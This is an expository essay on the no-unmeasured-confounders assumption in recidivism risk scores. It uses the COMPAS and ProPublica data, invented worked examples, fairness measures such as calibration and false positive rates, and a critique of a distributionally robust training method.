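# The no-unmeasured-confounders assumption in recidivism prediction from race and crime type

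## Recidivism prediction and what the assumption requires

Recidivism means reoffending after an arrest, a conviction or a release from custody. Judges, parole boards and probation officers have to estimate how likely it is, and in the United States many of them use a statistical tool that turns facts about a defendant into a risk score. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) lists pretrial release, parole and, in some states, sentencing as decisions where officials use such tools or are considering them. The best known is COMPAS, a commercial product from Northpointe (now Equivant), which scores people from 1 to 10.

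Every such tool uses a limited set of facts. A model that has only a person's race and type of crime has no information about their income, neighborhood or schooling, which may well affect whether the police arrest them again. Some methods for building fair models, and some claims that a model is fair or unfair, are valid only if the missing facts would add no information. Statisticians call this the assumption of no unmeasured confounders. A confounder is a factor that influences both of the things being compared and so distorts the comparison. The name covers several different assumptions, and a person can accept one and reject another.

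### How a recidivism model is built

A developer trains the model on records of past defendants. Each record contains features X (here just the type of crime), perhaps the person's race Z, and a label Y, the outcome that the model learns to predict. Y is usually 1 if the police rearrested the person within a fixed period, often two years, and 0 if they did not, so it is an imperfect measure of whether the person offended again.

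In training, the developer then estimates the share of people with Y = 1 for each combination of features, by counting if there are one or two features and by fitting a function that approximates the share if there are dozens. A new defendant gets a score S, which is an estimate of P(Y = 1 | X), or of P(Y = 1 | X, Z) if race is among the inputs. A court may then pick a cutoff and treat everybody above it as high risk.

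A hidden factor, C, is anything that affects Y but is missing from the inputs. A factor can be hidden in one model or dataset but not in another, and developers may leave it out on purpose. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport* (2021) describes a model that forecasts arrests for violent crime among people up for release at arraignment. The developers had data on race, zip code, employment and marital status but left all of it out of the training because of worries about bias. They dropped zip code because it usually reveals a person's race. The COMPAS formula does include education levels and whether a defendant has a job, as Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias*. But the public dataset that outside researchers use to study COMPAS contains demographics, criminal record, custody and scores, according to the survey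 *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Education can therefore be a hidden factor for these researchers even though the company's formula uses it.

### Conditional independence, calibration and false positives

Two things are conditionally independent given a third if, once we know the third, learning one of them says nothing more about the other. For the label and the hidden factors, the notation is Y ⊥ C | X, Z, and it means

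P(Y = 1 | X, Z, C) = P(Y = 1 | X, Z).

C can be related to rearrest and still satisfy the equation. Income, for example, could be closely correlated with rearrest across the whole population, as long as it adds no information about rearrest once crime type and race are known. Recording more variables does not always bring us closer to independence. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) describes the standard cases. If one variable affects a second only through a third, or if two variables are associated only because they share a cause, then holding the third variable or the shared cause fixed removes the association. But if two unrelated variables share an effect, holding that effect fixed creates an association between them. Suppose that heavy policing and actual offending both lead to arrest and are otherwise unrelated. They will still be related among arrested people,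 because those who offended little were usually heavily policed.

A score is calibrated if, among people given a risk of 40%, about 40% are rearrested. Calibration by race requires this within each racial group. Chouldechova's weaker definition requires only that the rearrest rate at each score be the same for every race, whatever that rate is. Only this version can be checked for COMPAS, because its scores, which run from 1 to 10, are not probabilities. Calibration is a statement of conditional independence. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) both express it as the condition that, given the score, group membership carries no further information about the outcome. In the present notation this is Y ⊥ Z | S, which does not include C.

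The false positive rate is the share of people not rearrested whom the tool had labelled high risk.

### The COMPAS data

Much of the evidence on this comes from a single Florida county, Broward. The newsroom ProPublica obtained the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 scored before trial. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that its reporters matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Treating medium and high scores as "higher risk", they found false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

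*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identifies an error in the two-year file. ProPublica rightly dropped people scored too late for a two-year follow-up, but only if they had not been rearrested. It kept the 998 who had been. Without them, the overall rearrest rate falls from 45.1% to 36.2%, from 51% to 43% among Black defendants and from 39% to 30% among white defendants. Among people labelled higher risk, the share rearrested falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, so ProPublica's best-known finding, the racial gap in those rates, still holds. Any argument that relies on the *level* of risk in these data needs the corrected file.

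### A worked example

Suppose that every defendant in some county faces a property charge, so that crime type cannot tell anyone apart. The hidden factor is the local job market. In areas of high unemployment the risk of rearrest is 60%, elsewhere it is 30%, and within either kind of area race makes no difference. Groups A and B are equally large. High-unemployment areas are home to 70% of A and 20% of B. Then

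A's risk = 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 30% = 51%

B's risk = 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 30% = 36%.

(The numbers are invented, and it is a coincidence that 51% is also the uncorrected rate for Black defendants in Broward County.)

| Defendant | Share of group | True risk | Score from crime type | Score from crime type and race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high unemployment | 70% | 60% | 43.5% | 51% |
| A, elsewhere | 30% | 30% | 43.5% | 51% |
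| B, high unemployment | 20% | 60% | 43.5% | 36% |
| B, elsewhere | 80% | 30% | 43.5% | 36% |

A model that uses crime type alone gives everyone a score of 43.5%. That is correct for the county's defendants as a whole, but 7.5 points too low for A and 7.5 points too high for B, so the model is not calibrated by race. Adding race as an input fixes this, whatever other features the model uses. If the score equals the true rearrest rate for every combination of inputs, and race is one of the inputs, then the rearrest rate among people who share a race and a score equals that score. This reasoning does not require C to be irrelevant.

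It also makes the scores less accurate for some individuals. A member of A from a low-unemployment area now gets a score of 51% when the true risk is 30%, an error of 21 points, compared with 13.5 under the cruder model. Members of B from high-unemployment areas now get scores that are too low by an even wider margin than before, at 36% against a true risk of 60%. The mean error falls from about 15 points to about 11, but 30% of A and 20% of B get worse estimates.

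Calibration cannot detect any of this, so someone could exploit it to discriminate deliberately. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a lender can discriminate against Black applicants by basing its risk estimates only on zip code and ignoring the other information it has, and the scores may still be calibrated. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives a similar example for the courts. Suppose 20% of Black defendants reoffend, and an algorithm uses prior arrests to sort them into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. If the algorithm ignores prior arrests for white defendants, they all get their group's average risk. With a cutoff between that average and 40%, the court detains some Black defendants and no white ones, even though the scores are calibrated and the same cutoff applies to everyone. The paper adds that there is no evidence of organizations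 doing this intentionally. The property-crime example involves no intent either, because the information is unavailable.

The missing information affects error rates too. Suppose a court treats anyone with a score of 50% or above as high risk. Scores based on crime type and race would put everyone in A and no one in B in that category, so the false positive rates would be 100% and 0%, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated by race. If the model had included unemployment, it would have flagged only residents of high-unemployment areas, and the rates would have been about 57% for A and 12.5% for B. The omission therefore accounts for part of the gap, but a large part would remain even with no hidden factor.

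Now take the model to a second county, where only 40% of A live in high-unemployment areas. Risk within each kind of area is unchanged. A's risk is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%, the model still says 51%, and it overstates the risk of A by 9 points. Calibration by race, which adding race had secured in the first county, is gone in the second. What moved is the second term in

P(Y = 1 | X, Z) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X, Z, C = c) × P(C = c | X, Z),

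where the sum runs over the values of C. The risk attached to each circumstance stayed fixed and the mix of circumstances did not.

Machine-learning researchers distinguish two ways in which data can change between places. Covariate shift makes features more or less common without changing the risk associated with them. Concept shift, which is what happened to A, changes that risk. Reddy and colleagues show that when a hidden factor influences both the features and the outcome, a change in how common that factor is can produce both shifts at once. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with the feature within every environment, but a model fitted to the pooled data predicts that it falls. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) describes concept shift as prevalent in tabular data, the kind courts have, and attributes it to missing variables and hidden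 confounders.

### Equal risk across races is a different claim

People who say that crime type "captures" the risk of reoffending may have either of two things in mind. They may mean that risk given crime type is the same for every race:

Y ⊥ Z | X.

Or they may mean that risk given crime type and race does not depend on the hidden factors:

Y ⊥ C | X, Z.

Neither claim implies the other. If 45% of each group lived in high-unemployment areas, both groups would have a risk of 43.5%, and race would not help predict rearrest. But within each group, the risk would still be 60% in high-unemployment areas and 30% elsewhere, so the hidden factor would matter as much as before. If instead A's risk were 51% and B's 36% in every area, race would matter, and knowing the area would add nothing once we knew race. In the original example both claims are false, but race adds nothing once we know both crime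 type and area (Y ⊥ Z | X, C), because the whole gap between 51% and 36% comes from where people live.

*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (2015) reports that adding indicators for white, black and hispanic to the models produced no substantial gain in accuracy, and that the researchers could predict race fairly well from the other features. They took these results to indicate that their features already held most of the information needed to predict recidivism. That conclusion seems too strong. The test supports equal or nearly equal risk across races, given a fairly rich set of features. It doesn't show whether income or neighbourhood would have improved the predictions, because the researchers didn't add them. In the 45% version of the example, a developer who ran the same test would find that adding race didn't improve the predictions, but would still be missing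 a factor that doubles the risk.

### The three forms of the assumption

Describing the people in a dataset requires no assumption about unmeasured confounders. For example, anyone can calculate from ProPublica's records that 45% of the Black defendants without a new arrest had a medium or high COMPAS score. The assumption is needed when someone extends such a number to people whom the data do not distinguish, to people whose outcomes nobody observed, or to a conclusion about what race causes.

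**The stability form** says that, given the recorded features, the label does not depend on hidden factors:

P(Y = 1 | X, Z, C) = P(Y = 1 | X, Z).

If the model leaves race out, Z drops from both sides and race joins the hidden factors, which is one reason people treat the two claims above as one. The stability form is the one at issue in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020), which raised the problem for race and crime type. Claims that a score is right for every kind of defendant depend on this form. Such a claim might cover poor and well-off members of the same race, or the next county as well as this one, provided the counties differ only in how common the features and hidden factors are. Methods claimed to keep error low in every sizeable subgroup using only recorded features also depend on it. The worked example is built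 so that the stability form is false, which causes the errors of 21 and 9 points.

**The missing-outcome form** concerns people whom a judge kept in jail. A detained defendant has little chance to commit a new crime, so earlier bail decisions censor the very outcomes that the tool is supposed to predict, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains. Write D = 1 for a released defendant and D = 0 for a detained one, and let Y(1) be what would happen if the person went free. The assumption is then

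P(Y(1) = 1 | X, Z, D = 0) = P(Y(1) = 1 | X, Z, D = 1).

In words, the assumption is that detained people, if released, would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same recorded features. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) face the same problem with 90,732 Pennsylvania court cases, where the label is failure to appear in court. Only 0.01% of defendants who were denied bail failed to appear, but they were in jail, so this rate doesn't measure how often they would have missed court if released. One remedy the researchers try is to give more weight to released defendants whose recorded features made release unlikely. They list two requirements for this method, "no unobserved confounders" and some chance of release in every case.

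Calibration figures and false positive rates depend on the missing-outcome form whenever an analyst computes them from released people and presents them as facts about all defendants. Suppose that in group A, judges, who can see what the file leaves out, release everyone from low-unemployment areas and half of the people from high-unemployment areas. About 46% of the released members are then rearrested. A model trained on them will predict a 46% risk for the whole group, when its true risk is 51% and the risk among those still in jail is 60%. If the judges had released people at random, the released would have represented the detained, and the missing-outcome form would have held even though the stability form was still false. The missing-outcome form fails when the factor that drives the outcome also drives the decision to release.

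**The causal-effect form** is about race as a cause. Let Y(z) stand for the outcome a person would have had if they had been of race z, a phrase whose meaning is itself in dispute. The assumption is that, for every z,

Y(z) ⊥ Z | X.

If the causal-effect form of the assumption holds, no hidden common cause links race with the outcome given the recorded features, so an analyst may read any remaining racial gap as an effect of race. For claims about bias in the tool itself, the score S replaces Y as the outcome. ProPublica found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after controlling for prior crimes, future recidivism, age and gender. This finding describes the scores without any assumption beyond the fit of the regression, but concluding that race *made* the scores higher requires the causal-effect form. *Algorithmic Bias in Recidivism Prediction*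 (2019) makes the causal reading explicit, so it tests its estimates against unmeasured confounders of increasing strength. The claim that a tool is free of racial bias because the gap vanishes after adjustment also depends on the causal-effect form.

We know every risk in the example exactly, but the risks don't determine whether race has an effect, because the same table fits two causal explanations. The gap between A and B is 15 points given crime type, and zero given crime type and area. If area is a common cause that the file omits, the 15 points are spurious and the effect of race is zero. If belonging to A is part of why people live in high-unemployment areas, the 15 points are an effect of race that runs through where they live.

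## The view that hidden factors make the assumption false

Duchi and colleagues expect the stability form to fail for recidivism. In 2023, they published a general method for training models in *Operations Research*. They give recidivism as an example of a task where the method's main assumption probably fails, but it is also one of the tasks on which they test the method.

The method is meant to solve a problem with ordinary training, which minimizes average error. A small group contributes little to the average, so a model can do badly on it and still look good overall. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) called this "representation disparity" in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. A developer who knows who belongs to which group can check each group's error separately, but often nobody has recorded the groups. Lenders in the United States, for example,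 may not ask applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination law. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong therefore want low error in every sufficiently large subpopulation, including those that nobody has named.

### Labels from annotators and labels from the police

Their method relies on the stability form, which Duchi and colleagues compare to the assumption of no unmeasured confounders in causal inference. This is only an analogy, because the stability form doesn't involve causes.

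The assumption is natural when human annotators produce the label by looking at X. In one of the experiments, the features are a pair of words and the label is a rating from 0 to 10 of how similar the words are. Thirteen people rated each pair. They saw the two words, so no hidden fact about the pair could have influenced them. They may disagree, but a researcher can measure the disagreement because several people labelled the same pair. (The assumption does need the same kind of people to rate every sort of word pair.)

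The rearrest label depends on what the defendant does after release and on what the police do, not on someone's reading of the defendant's file. The actions of both may depend on circumstances that the file leaves out. A researcher also can't observe the same defendant repeatedly to find out how much of the outcome was chance. Duchi and colleagues write that unobserved confounders such as income, location and education "likely vary with race", and that the distribution of the label given the type of crime is therefore likely to differ between racial groups.

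They give no data for this, and the argument is missing a step, because a factor can vary with race and still add nothing to a prediction of rearrest that already uses race and crime type. Data would be needed to tell whether income adds anything.

The paper also describes two different models without distinguishing them. In the introduction, crime type is the only feature and race defines the subgroups. The assumption that fails there is equal risk across races, Y ⊥ Z | X. In the later discussion of confounding, the model uses both race and crime type. Such a model already reflects the average circumstances of each racial group, so it no longer matters much whether income varies with race. In the version of the running example where 45% of each group live in high-unemployment areas, the hidden factor doesn't vary with race, and the stability form is still false. That hidden factors "likely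 vary with race" is therefore a good reason to expect racial gaps from a model that leaves race out, but the case against the stability form has to rest on how these factors affect rearrest.

### Training for the worst-off subpopulation

The remedy starts from a version of the method that takes the stability form for granted. The developer needs a loss ℓ, a number that measures how wrong a prediction was. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong yes-or-no prediction and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate. The developer then chooses α₀, the smallest share of the population that deserves protection, and considers every subpopulation of at least that size that one could form by making some features more common and others rarer. The quantity to minimize is the expected loss in the worst of them:

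R(θ) = max over Q of E[ E[ℓ(θ; X, Y) | X] ], with X drawn from Q.

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and Q for a subpopulation. Nobody has to search through the subpopulations one at a time, because the same number is the solution of a much simpler problem:

R(θ) = min over η of { (1/α₀) × E[(E[ℓ | X] − η)₊] + η }.

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The number η is a threshold, and only feature combinations with an expected loss above it contribute. Financial analysts call the formula conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst cases.

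In the original example, the features are crime type and race, and the cutoff is 50%. The model predicts rearrest for everyone in A and for no one in B. It is wrong about 49% of A and 36% of B, or 42.5% of the county. If α₀ is 40%, the worst-off subpopulation is entirely within A, and its error rate is 49%.

That calculation allows for shifts in X alone, which Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong call the marginal approach. An older approach, which they call joint, allows X and Y to shift together, so the worst-off 40% can be any 40% of people, including one picked by outcome. The model is wrong about 42.5% of the county, so we can pick a 40% made up entirely of its mistakes, where the error rate is 100%. This standard is very pessimistic, because many of those people had a 51% or a 36% risk and got the less likely outcome by chance, with no recorded or hidden circumstance that sets them apart.

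With a hidden factor the right answer lies in between. Suppose that we could see which defendants come from high-unemployment areas:

| Defendant | Share of county | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, elsewhere | 15% | 70% |
| B, high unemployment | 10% | 60% |
| A, high unemployment | 35% | 40% |
| B, elsewhere | 40% | 30% |

The worst-off 40% now includes everyone in the top two rows and some of the third, and its error rate is about 56%. The marginal approach's estimate of 49% is too low, and the joint approach's estimate of 100% is far too high.

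Duchi and colleagues show the weakness of the joint approach with a small regression problem, in which a model fits a straight line through the origin. The data has 85% of its points on the right, with a lot of random noise, and 15% on the left, with none. Ordinary training fits the right-hand group, and the average error is about 0.8 on the right and 1 on the left. Joint training gives the most weight to the points with the largest losses, which tend to be noisy points on the right, so it also fits the left-hand group poorly. Marginal training gives the most weight to regions where the *expected* loss is high, and it is the only one of the three that finds a line suited to both groups.

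Expected losses are hard to observe when every defendant is unique. The method therefore assumes that people with similar features have similar expected losses, and averages losses among them. It can move some of one person's loss to another, with a penalty that rises with the distance between their features and with a constant L. Chance errors mostly average out, while a real cluster of badly predicted people remains visible. The method becomes ordinary training when L is zero, because loss moves without penalty and everything averages out, and joint training when L is infinite, because no loss moves.

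Because the method makes such weak assumptions, it needs a lot of data. In the variant that Duchi and colleagues mostly use, the guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of people and d the number of features. Halving the error takes four times as much data with one feature and 2,048 times as much with ten. They prove that exponential dependence on the number of features is unavoidable under such weak assumptions, although the method did much better than the guarantee in their simulations. With 50 features, it beat both alternatives once there were more than 1,000 cases. In recidivism prediction, the obvious way to make the stability form more plausible is to record income, schooling and neighborhood, but every additional feature weakens the guarantee that the assumption is meant to provide.

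### Hidden factors of limited strength

If the stability form is false and the hidden factors are missing, the developer can still assume that their influence is limited. Duchi and colleagues define the data as "at most δ-confounded" for a loss ℓ if

| E[ℓ | X] − E[ℓ | X, C] | ≤ δ

for essentially every combination of X and C. In other words, learning the hidden factor would never change the expected loss by more than δ. The developer doesn't estimate δ but postulates it, which makes this a sensitivity analysis, a calculation of how much could go wrong if a hidden factor of a given strength existed.

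The method uses δ to penalize moving loss from one person to another. In the main variant, the penalty for moving a unit of loss between two people whose features are a distance D apart is proportional to L × D + 2δ. If δ is zero, loss moves without penalty between two defendants with identical recorded features, one rearrested and one not, and the method treats the difference in their outcomes as chance. A positive δ allows for the possibility that something hidden accounts for the difference, and penalizes averaging it away. As δ grows, less loss moves, until in the limit none does. Each person's own loss then counts in full, and the result is joint training. Duchi and colleagues add that the joint approach corresponds to a hidden factor that is the outcome itself. This is the strongest possible hidden factor, which explains why the joint standard is so severe.

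The definition also implies that if the data are at most δ-confounded, the true loss in the worst-off subpopulation can exceed the marginal figure by at most δ. This bound is useful only with a sensible value for δ, and the running example suggests that such a value is hard to find.

If the prediction for group A is fixed at 51%, 0–1 loss treats it as a prediction of rearrest. That prediction is wrong for 49% of the group overall, 40% of those from high-unemployment areas and 70% of the others. The largest departure from the average is 21 points, so δ is 0.21. Under squared loss, (prediction − Y)², δ is much smaller. It is also small under logarithmic loss, the usual choice for training a model that outputs probabilities.

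| Loss | Average for A | High unemployment | Elsewhere | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0.490 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.21 |
| Squared | 0.2499 | 0.2481 | 0.2541 | 0.004 |
| Logarithmic | 0.693 | 0.689 | 0.701 | 0.008 |

The defendants, the prediction and the hidden factor are the same in every row. Squared loss is so insensitive because a prediction of 51% gives a loss of 0.2401 if the person is rearrested and 0.2601 if not. These are nearly equal, so the probability of rearrest has little effect on the expected loss. At a prediction of exactly 50%, both losses would be 0.25, and δ would be zero even if the hidden factor completely determined who was rearrested. A small δ therefore doesn't show that a score is right. In all three rows, the score of 51% is 21 points too high for people from low-unemployment areas.

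A developer therefore can't reuse a value of δ from one loss for another. Calculating δ for a single prediction isn't safe either, because training tries many. At a prediction of 90%, the squared loss is 0.01 for a person who is rearrested and 0.81 for one who isn't, and δ for group A rises from 0.004 to about 0.17. To be valid throughout training, δ has to cover the worst prediction the model might make. For squared loss and predictions between 0 and 100%, that brings it back up to 0.21.

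The definition also takes the largest gap anywhere in the data, however few people it affects. In the county as a whole, δ under 0–1 loss is 0.24 because of the members of B from high-unemployment areas. They are a tenth of the county, but δ would be the same if they were a thousandth. Recording more variables can also make δ larger. A model that uses only crime type predicts no rearrest for anyone and is wrong 43.5% of the time overall and 60% in high-unemployment areas, so its δ is 0.165. Adding race raises δ to 0.24, even though it lowers the average error.

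The definition isn't wrong, because it bounds loss, which is what the method controls. But a judge or a defendant is more likely to care about how far off the risk estimate is, which δ does not measure. To choose δ sensibly, a developer would need some idea of how much rearrest rates vary with income or location among people of the same race and crime type, and then to convert that variation into the loss being used.

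Even a developer who knew all this might not like the scores that come from minimizing the worst expected squared loss. Suppose we could do this exactly, hidden factor included, with α₀ at 10% to protect every row of the county table. The model can't see the area, so it must give everyone in a group the same score, though each group includes people with a risk of 60% and people with a risk of 30%. Any score below 50% gives the people at 60% an expected loss above 0.25, and any score above 50% does the same to the people at 30%. The best choice is therefore to score everyone in the county at 50%, which keeps anyone's expected loss from exceeding 0.25. But the score then doesn't distinguish between people, and it isn't calibrated by race, since it overstates the risk of group B by 14 points.

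### The simulation with a hidden factor

Duchi and colleagues tested the δ version on simulated data with a numerical outcome. For a 15% minority, the outcome depends only on the features. For the other 85%, the simulation adds a hidden number C, drawn at random from a short list between −1 and 1. The researchers trained models without showing them C, aiming to protect the worst-off 10%. They then set C to the same value for everybody and measured the loss among the worst-off 5%. They compared ordinary, marginal and joint training with the δ version at several values of δ.

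The outcome was roughly what they expected. When the hidden factor was stronger, models trained with a larger δ did better, and the δ version did better than both ordinary and joint training. An early draft, *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts* by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, specifies that the δ version did better than the other two when δ was set to the absolute value of C, "so that it is exactly correct".

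The simulation is good evidence that the δ version works when a developer knows how strong the hidden factor is, but in recidivism prediction nobody knows this. The simulated factor, C, also differs from the ones that worried the researchers. C has the same distribution in the minority and the majority and affects only the majority's outcomes, whereas income, location and education matter to the researchers' argument because they vary with race.

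### The COMPAS experiment

For their real-data experiment, Duchi and colleagues used the version of the COMPAS data in the fairML toolkit. It has ten yes-or-no variables describing people's demographics and crimes. Seven of these split the data into two groups of more than ten people each, enough for a reasonable error estimate. The researchers fitted linear models with logistic loss, using all the features including race, and set α₀ to 40%. They explain that this roughly matches the non-white share of the United States population, which is not the same as the share among defendants in Broward County.

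They randomly split the data into 70% for training and 30% for testing, and repeated this 100 times. For each of the seven variables, they calculated the error rate among people who have the attribute and among people who don't, and recorded the higher of the two. The table shows this error in percent for ordinary training, and the change in percentage points under the other methods. The exponent p controls how heavily the largest losses count.

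| Split | Ordinary training | Joint, p = 2 | Joint, p = 1 | Marginal, L = 0.01 | Marginal, L = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 37.7 ± 0.8 | +10.0 ± 2.0 | +5.8 ± 1.7 | −0.7 ± 0.7 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Young | 44.6 ± 1.0 | +4.0 ± 1.7 | +1.2 ± 1.7 | +1.4 ± 1.1 | +0.4 ± 1.1 |
| Black | 37.7 ± 0.8 | +9.7 ± 1.7 | +5.2 ± 1.5 | −1.0 ± 0.7 | −1.4 ± 0.7 |
| Hispanic | 37.5 ± 0.9 | +9.6 ± 1.8 | +7.4 ± 1.9 | −1.7 ± 0.9 | −2.1 ± 0.9 |
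| Other race | 37.9 ± 1.1 | +10.9 ± 2.3 | +6.6 ± 2.1 | −2.4 ± 1.1 | −2.6 ± 1.1 |
| Female | 37.5 ± 0.9 | +9.2 ± 1.8 | +5.9 ± 1.7 | −1.5 ± 0.8 | −1.9 ± 0.8 |
| Misdemeanor | 37.6 ± 0.8 | +9.0 ± 1.6 | +5.1 ± 1.5 | −1.5 ± 0.7 | −1.8 ± 0.7 |

With p = 2, joint training had an error between 46% and 49% in every split, not much better than tossing a coin. Such high error is to be expected from a method that treats every unlucky outcome as a possible sign of a neglected group.

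Marginal training did better than ordinary training in six of the seven splits, by roughly 1 to 2.5 points. In the seventh, between young people and everyone else, it raised the error by 1.4 points with one setting and by 0.4 with the other, though the second increase is well within the margin of error. A method for the worst-off ought to help most on this split, because ordinary training has by far its highest error there.

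The paper's text doesn't match these numbers. It reports a largest improvement of 3%, in the young-versus-old split. In the table, the largest improvement is 2.6 points, for "other race". The error for "young" rises, and the error for "old" falls by at most 1.1 points. The early draft may explain part of the mismatch. It has the same sentence but a longer table, in which Duchi and colleagues also tried L = 10, 50 and 100. With L = 10, the error for "young" fell by 2.2 points, which is closer to the claim but still short of 3. Later versions, including a revision that cites work from 2021, keep the sentence but have a shorter table without the L = 10 row. In the abstract of the journal article, Duchi and colleagues count recidivism among the tasks on which their models "do well against unseen subpopulations".

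The omitted rows also matter because a developer has to choose L before knowing the test results, and the shorter table doesn't show that a poor choice can make results up to 10 points worse. With L = 50 and L = 100, marginal training was worse than ordinary training in all seven splits, and with L = 10 it made little difference outside the "young" column. The gains are also largest at the smallest value of L, which is a little odd because the method is the same as ordinary training at L = 0. So it isn't obvious that protecting the worst-off produced the gains.

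The experiment does not test the assumption. The researchers used the marginal method, which sets δ to zero, even though they had given recidivism as an example of a task where δ should be positive. They had no measurements of income, location or education, so they could not check whether these factors predict rearrest among people with the same recorded features.

The design of the test would have concealed a violation anyway. A random split puts the same mix of hidden circumstances into the training data and the test data. The seven splits all use recorded features, so they shift only X, which is the kind of shift the marginal method is built for. The closest the paper comes to a real change of population is a wine experiment, where the researchers trained models to predict quality ratings from the chemistry of 1,500 red wines and tested them on white wines. Marginal training beat the alternatives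 there, which is encouraging, but the paper has no equivalent for defendants, such as training in one county and testing in another. In the running example, a test like the one on the COMPAS data would find an error rate of 49% in group A, but it would not show that the rate is 70% for those who live outside the high-unemployment areas.

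## The view that a risk score can be fair without the assumption

Many claims about a risk score can be true even if the stability form is false for recidivism. For example, the police rearrest a definite share of the people with a given race and crime type, whatever the records leave out. In the running example, that share is 51% for group A, even though the group combines people whose rearrest rate is 60% with people whose rate is 30%.

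The usual measures of fairness are averages of the same kind. An analyst needs only scores, outcomes and race to check calibration and calculate error rates by race. With enough people, sampling error is small, and the analyst doesn't need to know why the police arrested anyone. This is an established way to judge educational and psychological tests. Chouldechova explains that specialists in that field describe a calibrated test as free from predictive bias.

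The claim's main strength is that it covers only average outcomes within each race, so it can be true even when the scores are wrong for many individuals.

### Why unequal base rates lead to unequal false positive rates

This approach also explains much of what ProPublica found in Broward County. Chouldechova explains these findings using three quantities for each racial group. The base rate, p, is the share of people with a new arrest. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high risk who have a new arrest. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool labelled low risk.

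Take a group of N people, of whom pN have a new arrest. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them. For each person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the (1 − p)N without a new arrest gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 members each, and that a tool has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60% and a false negative rate of 30% in both. In A, 510 people have a new arrest. The tool flags 357 of them, along with 238 of the 490 people without a new arrest, a false positive rate of 49%. In B, 360 people have a new arrest. The tool flags 252 of them, along with 168 of the other 640, a false positive rate of 26%. The false positive rate is nearly twice as high in A, although the other two measures are equal. To lower A's rate to B's while keeping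 the same PPV, the tool could flag only 193 of the 510 people in A with a new arrest, and would miss 62% of them.

The derivation uses only counts of people, so it needs no causal assumption. If two groups have different base rates and equal PPVs, they can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. This holds whether the base rates differ because of poverty, policing or anything else, so a gap in false positive rates is not evidence of a hidden factor.

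Strictly speaking, the argument needs equal PPVs, which calibration doesn't guarantee. Two groups can have the same rearrest rate at every score and still differ in PPV, because the high-risk members of one group may have mostly 9s and 10s and those of the other mostly 5s and 6s. But a similar result holds for the scores themselves. If a score is calibrated by race, its average in each group equals p. Write m₁ for the average score of people with a new arrest and m₀ for that of people without one. Then p = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, and so

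m₀ = p/(1 − p) × (1 − m₁).

If a risk score is calibrated in both groups, and people with a new arrest have the same average score in each, then people without one must have a higher average score in the group with the higher base rate, unless prediction is perfect. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* proves this result.

Chouldechova applied the argument to 6,150 Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data. The scores were approximately calibrated, and the PPVs were similar for any cutoff of 4 or higher. Some critics of ProPublica had argued for a cutoff of 7 instead of its 4, but the error rates were clearly unequal at 7 as well. Her base rates come from the file with the error that Barenstein found, but correcting it doesn't weaken her point. The factor p/(1 − p) is about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants in the original file, and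 about 1.8 times with the corrected rates.

The gap in false positive rates can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a court that gives everyone labelled high risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the average penalty differs between the races by the gap in false positive rates times the gap between the two penalties. With ProPublica's rates of 45% and 23%, and a maximum penalty one year longer than the minimum, Black defendants who would not have reoffended serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not have. She stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, so a calibration test can't show whether such a policy is acceptable.

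### Official tests by race

The US federal courts use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to plan supervision. In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (2016), Skeem and Lowenkamp examined how race, PCRA scores and later arrests were related, in response to critics who feared that using risk tools to reduce imprisonment would harm racial minorities. Their work is a standard example of testing for *differential prediction*, where people of different races with the same score reoffend at different rates. According to Chouldechova, initial tests suggested that the PCRA was calibrated by race, though not by gender. The result for race is reassuring, but the PCRA is also an easy case ethically because it is intended to support efforts to reduce risk, so a high score can lead to help instead of a longer sentence.

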